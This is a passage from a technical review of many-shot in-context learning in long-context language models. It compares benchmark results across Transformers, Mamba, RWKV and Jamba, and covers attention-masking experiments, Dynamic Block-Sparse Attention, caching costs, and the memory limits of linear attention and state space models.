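On BANKING77, many of the models that could do the task at all gained a lot from the second example per label and little after the third. On Discovery, nearly every model scored close to the 0.6% expected from picking a linking word at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 14.0% with one example per word but fell to 2.8% with five. A fine-tuned BERT scored 87.4%.

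The comparison with BERT puts prompting at a disadvantage. Discovery has at least 10,000 examples of each linking word, so a developer can fine-tune BERT on about 2,000 times as many examples as the 870 in the longest prompt. Telling apart 174 linking words, many of them near-synonyms, may require that much data.

Bertsch and colleagues object to Discovery and TacRED as tests of length for another reason. They found that accuracy on Discovery was near zero at every length and fell between 5 and 10 examples, while accuracy on TacRED fell between 1 and 10. A task on which accuracy falls with only 10 examples cannot show much about what happens at 1,000. Both studies found that more examples helped on BANKING77, the one dataset they share.

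The zeros in LongICLBench also have a cause unrelated to length. Six of the nine open Transformers scored exactly zero on GoEmotions with a prompt of only 800 tokens. A model that answered "joy" every time would get about 18 of the 500 questions right, because the test set is balanced across 28 labels, so these six were most likely writing something other than a label from the list. Li and colleagues used base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and, unlike Bertsch and colleagues, did not restrict the output to valid labels.

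### Mamba and RWKV in LongICLBench

LongICLBench included two models without attention, Mamba and RWKV, both of which carry a fixed-size state forward. Li and colleagues concluded that Transformers consistently outperformed these recurrent models on every dataset. Mamba scored zero on all six tasks at every length.

The models compared differ in at least three ways: architecture, size and the length of text they were trained on. Mamba had 2.8 billion weights, against 6 to 7 billion for the open Transformers. Mamba was trained on stretches of 2,000 tokens and RWKV on 4,000, while most of the Transformers were trained on 32,000 or more. RWKV's size is uncertain because the paper lists it as 3 billion weights in one place and 7 billion in another.

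Training length is a plausible explanation for RWKV's results. On BANKING77, its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 21.2% as the prompt grew to 4,000 tokens, then fell to 0.4% at 7,000, just past the length it was trained on. On GoEmotions, where the longest prompt had 4,000 tokens, RWKV scored 4% to 9% and beat most of the open Transformers. Training length cannot explain Mamba's score of zero at 800 tokens, but six Transformers also scored zero there. These results are weak evidence against recurrent designs, and a better test would compare models of equal size trained on equal lengths.

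### Grouping demonstrations by label

The order of the examples can matter as much as their number. Bertsch and colleagues found that randomly reordering 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reordering 10. But grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama 2 on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points.

Li and colleagues also found that grouping demonstrations by label lowered accuracy on TacRED, where they used 123 demonstrations in about 10,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 59.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 79.6% to 57.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 51.6% to 5.1% for Mistral-7B. Some models did well only on labels near the end of the prompt. A developer who exports examples from a sorted table would run into this problem without any sign that the prompt was too long.

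### Similar-sample and all-sample tasks

A model can answer a BANKING77 question by finding the two or three most similar messages and copying their label, but it can't solve a competition maths problem this way because no earlier problem contains the answer. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) proposed the sample learning ratio to measure this difference. For each prompt length, they measured the score after removing the 10% of demonstrations least similar to the test item. They then restored those and measured the score again after removing the most similar 10%.

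```
ratio(l) = score without the least similar 10% / score without the most similar 10%
sample learning ratio = average of ratio(l) over l = 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, ..., 64,000 tokens
```

Zou and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without the least similar examples by its accuracy without the most similar ones. If those scores were 80% and 64%, the ratio would be 1.25. A ratio well above 1 means that the model depends on a few close matches, and they call such a task similar-sample learning. They call a task with a ratio close to 1 all-sample learning, reasoning that no small group of examples is decisive. To check that the drop in accuracy did not come from losing whole labels, they replaced the removed examples with dissimilar ones that had the same label, and the pattern held.

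Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, has five similar-sample tasks, four of them classification, and eleven all-sample tasks, including maths problems, science questions, news summaries and word sorting. They tested 12 models on prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table shows average scores for some of the models.

| Model | Type of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
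| Llama-3.1-70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Similar-sample | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | Similar-sample | 32.1 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Large | All-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
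| Qwen2-72B | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

On similar-sample tasks, scores roughly doubled between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A further test on BANKING77 and Clinic-150 confirmed that the gains came from demonstrations similar to the query. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B scored almost the same with only the most similar tenth of the demonstrations as with all of them, and the scores converged at 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues had already drawn the same conclusion about classification, partly because blocking most attention between demonstrations barely changed accuracy.

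The name "all-sample" implies more than the ratio can show. The ratio would also be 1 if the demonstrations hardly mattered, since removing any tenth of them would then make no difference. Demonstrations seem to matter little in several of these tasks. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 3 points from 16 times as many tokens, and when Zou and colleagues compared new demonstrations with repeated copies of old ones, some tasks benefited little from the new ones.

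The collapse at 128,000 tokens therefore has less to do with learning from examples than it first appears. Llama-3.1-70B scored 53.3 with 1,000 tokens of examples and 18.6 with 128,000, so with the longer prompt the model lost an ability it already had. On maths problems at 128,000 tokens, it repeated steps, got stuck in loops and made arithmetic mistakes. It answered that there are 42 ways to choose two things from nine, though with shorter prompts it had correctly answered 36. On news summaries, it did not keep to the one-sentence format.

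Zou and colleagues suspect that training caused the collapse in Llama 3.1's accuracy. The long texts that Meta used to fine-tune the model averaged about 38,000 tokens, so its fine-tuning included little text as long as 128,000 tokens. This evidence is circumstantial. However, full attention alone does not cause the collapse, because the accuracy of Qwen2-72B, a Transformer of nearly the same size, held steady. The team tested the largest models in compressed form, with each weight stored in fewer bits, and found roughly the same trend in uncompressed versions.

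### Jamba in two benchmarks

Jamba-1.5-Mini, from AI21 Labs, is the only partly recurrent model in ManyICLBench. Most of its layers are Mamba layers, and about one in eight uses attention. On similar-sample tasks, it peaked at 32,000 tokens and had lost 3 points by 128,000. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64,000 and then lost nearly 5 points, ending less than a point from Jamba. On all-sample tasks, Zou and colleagues name only the Llama 3.1, Qwen2, GLM-4 and Gemini models as making good use of demonstrations up to 16,000 tokens. Jamba is not on that list, but neither are the Mistral and Phi-3 models, which are all Transformers.

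A second benchmark ranked Jamba first. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of long-prompt task, including many-shot learning on the same five classification datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used. It replaced the labels with numbers, so that "location" might become 0, and a model had to learn the labels from the demonstrations because it could not guess them from their meaning. The table shows average accuracy for a few of the models that accept at least 128,000 tokens.

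| Model | 8,000 tokens (%) | 32,000 (%) | 64,000 (%) | 128,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 81.0 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 79.8 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.6 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 70.8 | 57.2 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 28.1 |

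Jamba's score rose at every step, and at 128,000 tokens it was the highest of the 22 long-window models in the main comparison. Its lead over Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 9.7 points at 8,000 tokens to 7.1 at 128,000, so the lead did not come from handling longer inputs better.

The two benchmarks probably show different trends because their tests differ. ManyICLBench keeps the original labels, includes dialogue relations and geometric shapes among its similar-sample tasks, and repeats examples when a dataset runs out. The same model, Llama-3.1-70B, lost 13 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens in ManyICLBench and almost nothing in HELMET.

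Jamba uses recurrent layers in place of most attention layers and still learns well from thousands of short examples. The recurrent layers may not be responsible for this learning, because the remaining attention layers can look up any demonstration directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the wider literature. Purely linear or recurrent models still trail Transformers on in-context learning and on finding facts in long texts, but quality rises steeply with the addition of a few full-attention layers.

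Many-shot scores in HELMET also correlated poorly with scores on most of its other categories of long-context tasks. Jamba's score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 62.1 to 14.6 over the same lengths at which its classification improved, and Llama-3.1-8B's ranking score fell almost identically. Several open models beat commercial ones on many-shot learning but did much worse than them on other tasks. Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning may harm in-context learning.

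### Tasks that gain nothing from more examples

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found a split between knowledge and reasoning in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* The paper introduced LOFT, a benchmark with 35 datasets, five of them for many-shot learning. Four of the five come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and have only 104 to 150 examples each. The fifth is a dialogue task from LongICLBench with 274 examples at 128,000 tokens.

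Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a growing share of the available examples. Accuracy rose steadily on the dialogue task, on working out dates, and on identifying the type of error in a translation. It did not rise on tracking seven objects as people swap them, or on deciding who is telling the truth in a chain of claims. They suggest that models reach the limit of what examples can teach sooner on more complicated tasks. A solved puzzle about one set of swaps helps little with the next, much as extra unrelated questions did not help on Natural Questions.

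The models had similar average accuracy but differed widely on individual tasks. Claude 3 Opus averaged 74%, GPT-4o 70% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 68%, but on the object-tracking task GPT-4o scored 81% and Gemini 33%. With at most 100 test questions per dataset, a gap of a few points on one task could be chance, but a 48-point gap is too large for that.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division across 11 open models. With more demonstrations, classification improved steadily and summaries improved slowly, but translation and most reasoning tasks showed no clear trend. Maths improved only when the demonstrations included worked solutions and the model was strong. Results differ on the translation-error task, which improved steadily in LOFT but counts as an all-sample task in ManyICLBench, so a task's type may depend on the model and the prompt.

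### Usable size and the choice of attention

A window's usable size is the longest prompt at which accuracy is still near its best. Accuracy curves can measure this size, which is often far below the advertised length. Claude 3 Opus accepted 200,000 tokens, but on the DialogRE task in LongICLBench its score peaked at 30.3 with 13,000 tokens and reached zero at 32,000. In HELMET, Gemini 1.5 Flash did best at 8,000 tokens, the shortest length Yen and colleagues tried.

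Usable size depends on the model, the task and the format. For Llama-3.1-70B on classification, it was about 64,000 tokens in ManyICLBench and at least 128,000 in HELMET. A developer who wants to use 2,000 demonstrations therefore has to plot accuracy against the number of examples for that task. A flat curve is harder to interpret than a falling one, because the model may be ignoring the added examples, or reading them but with nothing left to learn from them.

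These curves do not isolate the effect of the attention design, because ordinary Transformers differ from one another by more than they differ from the alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B-1M and Qwen2.5-14B-1M, two sizes from the same family with the same advertised context window, scored 47.1% and 90.5% at 128,000 tokens in HELMET. A gap between Jamba and a Transformer could therefore come from size, training text, training length or instruction tuning as easily as from attention.

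Two projects from 2026 remove some of these differences. *DashAttention* compares models trained with full attention to models trained with a sparse pattern, and tests both on HELMET using full attention. The table gives their many-shot scores.

| Size of model (weights) | Trained with full attention | Trained with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 48.2 |
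| 8 billion | 56.0 | 59.0 |

At all three sizes, the sparse-trained model scored 2 to 3 points higher, so sparse training did not hurt many-shot learning here. The gain is small compared with the noise in the test, since the smallest model beat the two larger ones under both kinds of training. Both versions used full attention during the test, so the scores do not show how well a model learns from examples when it skips most token pairs while reading them.

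*Priming* (2026) changes the computation at test time. It built hybrids with about eight billion weights from a pretrained Transformer, keeping attention in half of the layers. In the other half, some versions used a recurrent state and one used a sliding window. Every recurrent version beat the sliding-window version by at least 5.5% on prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. That figure is an average over several benchmarks, including HELMET's tests of recall, summarising and document ranking, so it does not show the difference for many-shot learning alone.

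## Experiments that block attention between examples

A masking experiment takes one trained model and changes only which tokens can attend to which, whereas benchmarks compare models that also differ in size, training text and many other respects. To block a pair of tokens, the software sets the pair's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. Any change in accuracy then comes from the missing connections or from the model not having been trained without them.

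### Blocks of 50 examples

Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into equal-sized blocks. A token could attend to earlier tokens in its own block, to the two blocks before it, and to the first block of the prompt, which served as an attention sink. The test item could attend to everything.

On BANKING77, Llama 2 with a 32,000-token context reached 95% of its full-attention accuracy with blocks of 50 examples. The other classification datasets needed blocks of about the same size. With fewer than ten examples per block, accuracy was close to zero.

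With blocks of 50, an example at the end of the prompt can still attend directly to 199 others: 49 in its own block, 100 in the two blocks before it and 50 in the first block. On BANKING77, these come to about 5,500 tokens, more than the original Llama 2's entire context window. Information can also travel further indirectly, because each layer can carry it two blocks forward. Over Llama 2's 32 layers, it could cross 64 blocks, or 3,200 examples.

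The saving grows with the number of blocks. For B blocks, full causal attention computes about B²/2 block-sized squares of scores between demonstrations, and the mask keeps 3.5B − 6 of them. This is 58% of the scores with 500 demonstrations, 32% with 1,000, and 11% with 3,000.

Bertsch et al. and Xiao et al., whose teams overlap, both removed parts of the mask one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All results use blocks of 50, and the test item can attend to every demonstration.

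| What a block can attend to | BANKING77, 500 examples (Bertsch and colleagues) | BANKING77, 800 examples (Xiao and colleagues) | Average of five datasets (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before it | 80.0 | 81 | 84 |
| First block, two blocks before, itself | 77.5 | 80 | 82 |
| First block, one block before, itself | 75.1 | not tested | not tested |
| First block, itself | 62.2 | 34 | 27 |
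| One block before, itself | 51.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Itself only | 18.7 | 2 | 9 |

The three-part mask loses between 1 and 2.5 points, and removing either the first block or the neighbouring blocks loses far more. The two teams got similar results for the three-part mask but very different results when blocks attended only to the first block and themselves, probably because one test used 10 blocks and the other 16. Xiao and colleagues found that the pattern without neighbouring blocks performs well only with fewer than four blocks.

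The pattern resembles Longformer's, with the neighbouring blocks acting as the local window and the first block as a set of global tokens. The test item's access to every example matters because, with only the window and the first block, a test item after 3,000 demonstrations could attend directly to about 150 of them. Longformer gave question tokens similar access by making them global, but it was trained with that pattern, whereas Llama 2 had not been trained with this mask.

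### Why the start of the prompt matters

An earlier masking study, *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had the opposite aim of letting demonstrations attend to more of the others. In an ordinary prompt with four demonstrations, the first has none before it and the last has three. Gong and colleagues put copies of demonstrations 2, 3 and 4 in front, so the prompt ran 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then the test item. A sliding window let each original attend to itself and the three other demonstrations immediately before it, but not to its own copy.

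The experiments tested LLaMA models on six classification tasks, with the labels replaced by unrelated words so that the models had to learn the mapping from the examples. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% with an ordinary prompt and 65.0% with repeated demonstrations and a sliding window. Without the window, repetition raised accuracy only to 60.2%, probably because the model could copy each label from the demonstration's earlier appearance.

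The window included the special token that marks the start of a sequence. When Gong and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.2%, below the 43.1% expected from guessing. According to them, the model treats a window without a start token as a fragment because it trained only on sequences that had one.

In the last row of the table, each block attends only to itself, so it has no start token, and its position numbers may begin in the tens of thousands. These differences probably explain much of the collapse to 9%. Parallel context windows also prevented groups of examples from attending to one another and did much better, but there every group began at the first position, like a new prompt. We therefore can't use the 9% score to judge how much examples need to attend to one another.

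Some newer models depend less on a sink. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tests a method that omits the sink by default, with and without an added fixed block of the first 1,024 positions. On the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, adding the block recovered most of the loss in one retrieval test at 512,000 tokens. On the 35-billion-weight model, it made little difference in similar tests.

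Gong and colleagues also varied how many other demonstrations each one could attend to, this time choosing demonstrations similar to the test item. Accuracy was 60.8% when each demonstration could attend to no others, 71.3% with one, 74.0% with two and 74.3% with three, so most of the gain came from attending to a single other demonstration. The method nearly doubles the demonstration text, and its advantage over an ordinary prompt disappeared at about 16 demonstrations on SST-2.

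### Looking up similar examples

Bertsch and colleagues propose that a model may need a thousand examples, even if each one needs to attend to only a few neighbours, because the model retrieves from its own prompt. When it reaches the test item, it attends to the most relevant examples and uses their labels. Alternatively, the model may gradually build up a rule by relating many examples to one another. If the retrieval explanation is right, masking most long-range attention between examples should do little harm, provided that the test item can still attend to all of them.

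In a second experiment, Bertsch and colleagues kept the block size fixed and added blocks. With blocks of about ten examples or more, every added block raised accuracy, although it did not let any example attend directly to more of the others. With smaller blocks, accuracy was lower with many blocks than with one. They attribute this to poor representations of the individual examples. However, even with blocks of five, an example can attend to up to 19 others, which is more than many few-shot prompts contain. The number of breaks in the text may have caused some of the drop.

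The two long-window versions of Llama 2 were also good at retrieving labels from the prompt. When Bertsch and colleagues included the test questions among 250 labelled demonstrations, they gave the right label 98 to 99% of the time.

When Bertsch and colleagues sorted the examples by label, accuracy on Clinic-150 fell by 25.7 points. Sorting leaves every example in the prompt, so the drop is hard to explain if the model only searches for the closest match. They conclude that examples need to be read alongside examples with *different* labels, and that this works only over short distances. That is compatible with the block experiment, where random order gave every block a mixture of labels.

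Another possible explanation is that the model gives the test item the last label in the prompt, even if it could have found a better match. In a sorted prompt of 1,169 examples with 151 labels, about 87% of examples have the same label as the one before, and a model trained to continue text may pick up that pattern. Nobody has separated the two explanations here.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% with random blocks to 76.4% when they grouped similar examples into the same block, even though grouping ought to have helped a method that selects whole blocks for each question. Swapping 10% of the examples between groups raised accuracy to 81.0%. Diversity within a block seems to matter, perhaps because the contrast makes each example more informative or because it keeps the model from becoming biased toward one answer.

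### Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention

Xiao and colleagues turned the mask into a working method, Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention (DBSA), which needs no training. It has two stages.

1. **Encoding.** The software splits the demonstrations into random blocks of 50 and processes them with the three-part mask. It stores the keys and values of every block before applying the rotary position encoding. A new block costs the same to add however many blocks already exist, because it attends to only three others.
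2. **Answering.** For each question, the word-matching retriever BM25 selects 30% of the blocks. The first block is always included. The software joins their stored keys and values, renumbers the positions as if the selected text were one continuous prompt, and lets the question attend to all of it.

When the context holds 3,000 demonstrations in 90,000 tokens, each question attends to about 900 of them, selected for that question, and the model processes each demonstration only once.

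Reusing blocks outside their original context can lower accuracy. Xiao and colleagues compared DBSA with ordinary processing of the same selected examples. DBSA lost zero to two points when they selected whole blocks. When they selected individual examples, it lost three or four, presumably because an example's stored representation depends on neighbours that the selection left out. Reversing the order of the selected blocks lowered DBSA's average accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%, but made almost no difference when the model processed the reversed prompt from scratch.

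### Cached, retrieved and fine-tuned

Xiao and colleagues compared DBSA with three alternatives: a fixed prompt with all the demonstrations, processed once and cached; retrieving 30% of the demonstrations for each question and processing them afresh; and fine-tuning with LoRA on the same demonstrations. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with 90,000 tokens of demonstrations on one A100 GPU. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

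| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Setup time | Questions per second | Time for 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, cached | 91 | 13 seconds | 6.8 | 25 minutes |
| Retrieved examples, no cache | 91 | 2 seconds | 0.4 | 7 hours |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 83 | Over 40 minutes | 8.9 | Over 58 minutes |
| DBSA | 90 | 7 seconds | 7.7 | 22 minutes |

Caching accounts for nearly all of the time saved over retrieval. A cached prompt with full attention is 17 times as fast per question as fresh retrieval, while DBSA is another 13% faster but loses one point of accuracy. The mask removes 89% of the attention scores between demonstrations, but the feed-forward layers do the same work as before, so setup time falls by only about half.

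DBSA helped more on the older Llama-2-7B, which lacks grouped-query attention. With 30,000 tokens of demonstrations, DBSA answered 3.4 questions per second and the fixed cached prompt 1.5. Accuracy was 82% for DBSA, 84% for the fixed prompt, 85% for retrieval and 77% for LoRA. (The paper prints an average of 84% for DBSA, but its five dataset scores average 82%.)

A fine-tuned model answers slightly faster than DBSA because it has no demonstrations to attend to, but it takes 40 minutes longer to set up. At the speeds in the table, it would have to answer about 137,000 questions to make up that time. Fine-tuning also needs more data. LoRA reached 90.4% after training on the full datasets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples, while DBSA reached 90.0% with about 3,000. These comparisons are for one task at a time. A company using DBSA for hundreds of tasks would have to store an 11 GB cache for each,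 or rebuild it when needed.

*MILO* (Zhao, Tan et al., 2026) reduces that storage. Demonstrations in a shared format produce similar keys and values, so a few basic patterns, plus a record of how they combine for each token, can reproduce a block fairly closely. With 512 demonstrations on Qwen2.5-7B, halving the cache lowered average accuracy over six tasks from 75.3% to 72.5%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on BANKING77 but by more than five points on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems.

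### A few similar examples on top of a cached prompt

A simpler compromise keeps full attention. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) cached a large set of random demonstrations and added 20 similar to each question. One variant replaced the random set with demonstrations close to the centres of clusters of test questions. If the questions are not known in advance, a developer can make this replacement progressively as they arrive.

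They estimate the cost from the number of attention scores. Suppose the cached demonstrations take up c tokens, the similar ones s and the question t:

```
all similar, no cache:  n²
mixed:                  c(s + t) + (s + t)²
```

Let n be the length of the whole prompt. Since c + s + t is about n, the mixed prompt takes about (s + t)/n as many scores. If demonstrations and questions are roughly equal in length, this fraction is 21/200 for 200 demonstrations, a reduction of almost ten times, and 21/50 for 50, a reduction of a little over two times. The feed-forward work shrinks in the same proportion, because the model processes only s + t new tokens.

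With Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the mixed prompts did as well as prompts containing only similar examples on the tasks where similar examples worked best. They beat the similar-only prompts on ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on MetaTool, which asks the model to choose a software tool. The MetaTool result complicates the retrieval account, because similar examples alone gave almost no improvement over no demonstrations, while random examples helped and the mixture did better than random examples alone. The random examples must therefore have supplied something other than close matches, perhaps the range of possible answers.

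### Tasks beyond classification

Every block-masking result so far comes from classification, the only category of task in which Zou and colleagues found a very high reliance on similar examples. Xiao and colleagues exclude tasks that require combining all the demonstrations, such as estimating the percentage of positive reviews in a set.

Retrieval looks like a weaker explanation for gains on reasoning tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gave models demonstrations with worked solutions and compared the most similar problems with the most dissimilar ones. If lookup explained the gains, the similar problems should have helped consistently more, and their advantage should have grown with the number of demonstrations. The results did not fit that prediction, and the paper notes that two problems can look alike but need different methods. Because the experiments did not mask any attention, they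 provide little evidence on whether worked examples need to attend to one another.

*Learning When to Attend* (2026) gives a hint that attention between examples may matter. It trains a model to use local attention by default and attend to the whole prompt only when needed. The model used this wider attention at more positions during in-context learning than during recall tasks, which the paper attributes to comparing patterns across demonstrations. However, a model may use links between examples that it doesn't need.

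Two studies of the small Gemma-2 model cut attention links between examples directly, using short prompts with tasks such as naming a country's capital. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the information passing along a link with what the model computes for random words in the same layout, which preserves the format and avoids unfamiliar fragments. The links within each example, from each example's output to the end of the prompt, and from the test word to the end were kept. The model retained at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capitals and on capitalising words.

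Restoring attention between examples brought ten-example accuracy back to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. On four of the five, it was enough to let each example attend to the one just before it, consistent with the large effect of a single neighbour in Gong and colleagues' test. The larger Gemma-2 models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, also did worse on most tasks without attention between examples.

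In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what attention between examples does by studying the function vector, a pattern of activity at the end of the prompt that represents the task. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. For prompts with 3 to 10 examples, the vector was close to a weighted sum of the vectors that individual examples produced, with or without attention between examples.

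Attention between examples mainly changed how much weight each example received. When two thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one rule, it shifted weight towards the unambiguous third. If the same holds for hundreds of examples, a test item could combine evidence from all of them under a block mask, and the mask would do the most harm when many examples are misleading on their own. Wang and colleagues tested at most 20 examples, and used that many only in a preliminary check on two tasks.

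*Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) shows theoretically that sparse attention can struggle with tasks in which a model must first combine information from the whole text and then use the result to decide what to look up. This is true even when information from every token can eventually reach the output, whereas full attention needs only two layers. The masks discussed here still let the test item attend to the whole prompt, so the model could probably do both steps at the test item's tokens. The masks are more likely to fail when the demonstrations have to be compared with one another first.

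In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DBSA on Qwen2.5-7B with three sets of maths problems, which is the nearest thing to a many-shot test on mathematics. Their own method, also called AdapShot, chooses how many demonstrations to use for each question. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | 256, full attention | 512, full attention | DBSA | AdapShot |
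|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.6 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 34.3 | 64.9 |
| MathQA | 1.2 | 48.3 | 23.2 | 32.3 | 52.4 |
| SVAMP | 13.6 | 14.6 | 45.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 |

On GSM8K, DBSA did worse than the model with no demonstrations, but on SVAMP it beat the full prompt by 28 points. DBSA selects examples for each question as well as masking attention, so neither result shows the effect of the mask alone. The baselines also vary widely. Doubling the demonstrations halved accuracy on MathQA, and Zhao and colleagues report 68.4% on SVAMP for the same model with 512 uncompressed demonstrations, whereas Ou and colleagues report 45.6%. Exact matching probably adds to this variation, since it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error.

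AdapShot processes each demonstration separately, starting from the first position, and then rotates the stored keys to their new places in the prompt. Surprisingly, it had the highest score on all three datasets even though the demonstrations never attend to one another. Its choice of examples may explain its high scores, but the result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that parallel windows fail when each holds a single example. A decisive test would give one model the same few hundred worked solutions twice, once with full attention and once with the block mask, and keep everything else the same.

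## Tests on synthetic tasks with a controlled number of examples

The masking experiments removed links between tokens but otherwise kept ordinary attention. Linear attention and state space models store no earlier tokens and instead carry a fixed-size summary through the prompt. To measure what that summary loses, researchers train small models from scratch on artificial tasks. They give each architecture the same data and about the same number of weights, and they set the exact number of examples in the prompt.

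### Linear attention

Ordinary attention takes the exponential of the product of a query and a key. The exponential ties the two together, so the software has to compute a score for every pair. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced it with a score that separates. A function φ, the feature map, transforms each query and each key on its own, and the score is the product φ(query) · φ(key). The software can then add up the keys and values first and bring in the query last:

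```
S_i = S_(i−1) + φ(key_i) × value_i
z_i = z_(i−1) + φ(key_i)
output_i = (φ(query_i) · S_i) / (φ(query_i) · z_i)
```

The first line multiplies every number in the transformed key by every number in the value, so S is a square matrix if the two have the same length. The vector z is used for normalization, like the denominator in softmax. S and z stay the same size however long the prompt gets.

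Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a φ that adds one to positive numbers and takes the exponential of negative ones, which keeps every score positive. To match the softmax exactly, φ would have to produce infinitely many numbers, so linear attention is a different operation from softmax attention.

A linear attention head of width 128, the width used in Llama-3.1-8B, keeps a fixed 128 × 128 table, so each new token takes as much arithmetic as attending to 128 earlier tokens, however long the prompt is. At two bytes per number, the tables for all 32 heads in each of 32 layers take up 32 MiB. Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache reaches that size after 256 tokens, or about eight demonstrations of 30 tokens. Details from the ninth demonstration onward have to share space with what the tables already hold.

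### Mamba's selective state

Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, belongs to the state space models. A layer splits its input into D channels and keeps N numbers, the state h, for each. At every token it updates the state and reads from it:

```
h_t = Ā_t × h_(t−1) + B̄_t × x_t
y_t = C_t × h_t
```

Here x is the input to the channel and y is the output. Ā sets how much of the old state is kept, B̄ sets how much of the new token is added, and C sets what the layer reads out. Ā and B̄ both depend on a step size Δ. In the simplest case, Ā is e^(−Δ) and B̄ is proportional to 1 − e^(−Δ). A step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds almost nothing of the new token, while a step of 5 replaces more than 99% of the state.

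Earlier state space models such as S4 used the same parameters Δ, B and C for every token, so they could not skip a filler word and keep a name. Mamba computes all three from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. Each layer's state has N numbers for each of D channels, so the computation for a prompt of L tokens grows in proportion to L × D × N. In Gu and Dao's tests, a Mamba language model with three billion weights matched Transformers twice its size.

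Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, rewrite a Mamba layer as linear attention with an extra weight on each past token. The weight is the fraction of the token that the gate let in, multiplied by the fraction kept at each later step.

### What a fixed-size memory has to give up

Reading from the table S returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. The sum contains only the right value if the keys are orthogonal, meaning their overlaps with each other are zero. According to *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), a table built from keys of d numbers can separate at most d orthogonal keys, and retrieval gets gradually worse as more keys are added.

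Suppose the query overlaps by 1 with the right key and by 0.1 with each of 1,000 others. Linear attention then gives the right value about 1% of the weight. Softmax attention can multiply the scores by 15 before taking exponentials, which raises the right value's share to 99.9%.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how well any model with a fixed-size state can copy a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D. The model must write the copy from its state alone, so a state with M possible settings can produce at most M different copies. There are D^L possible strings, so the model succeeds with probability at most M/D^L. To succeed more than half the time, the model needs a state of roughly L × log₂ D bits, regardless of its number of weights or computation time. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives a similar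 bound for lookup, where storing n pairs takes at least n × log₂ V bits if each value is one of V tokens.

Most prompts are far too short to reach these limits. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a thousand 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same count, 1,000 demonstrations of 30 tokens each take up about 59 KB, far less than the 32 MiB in the example above. The more useful question is how much of its state a trained layer can use.

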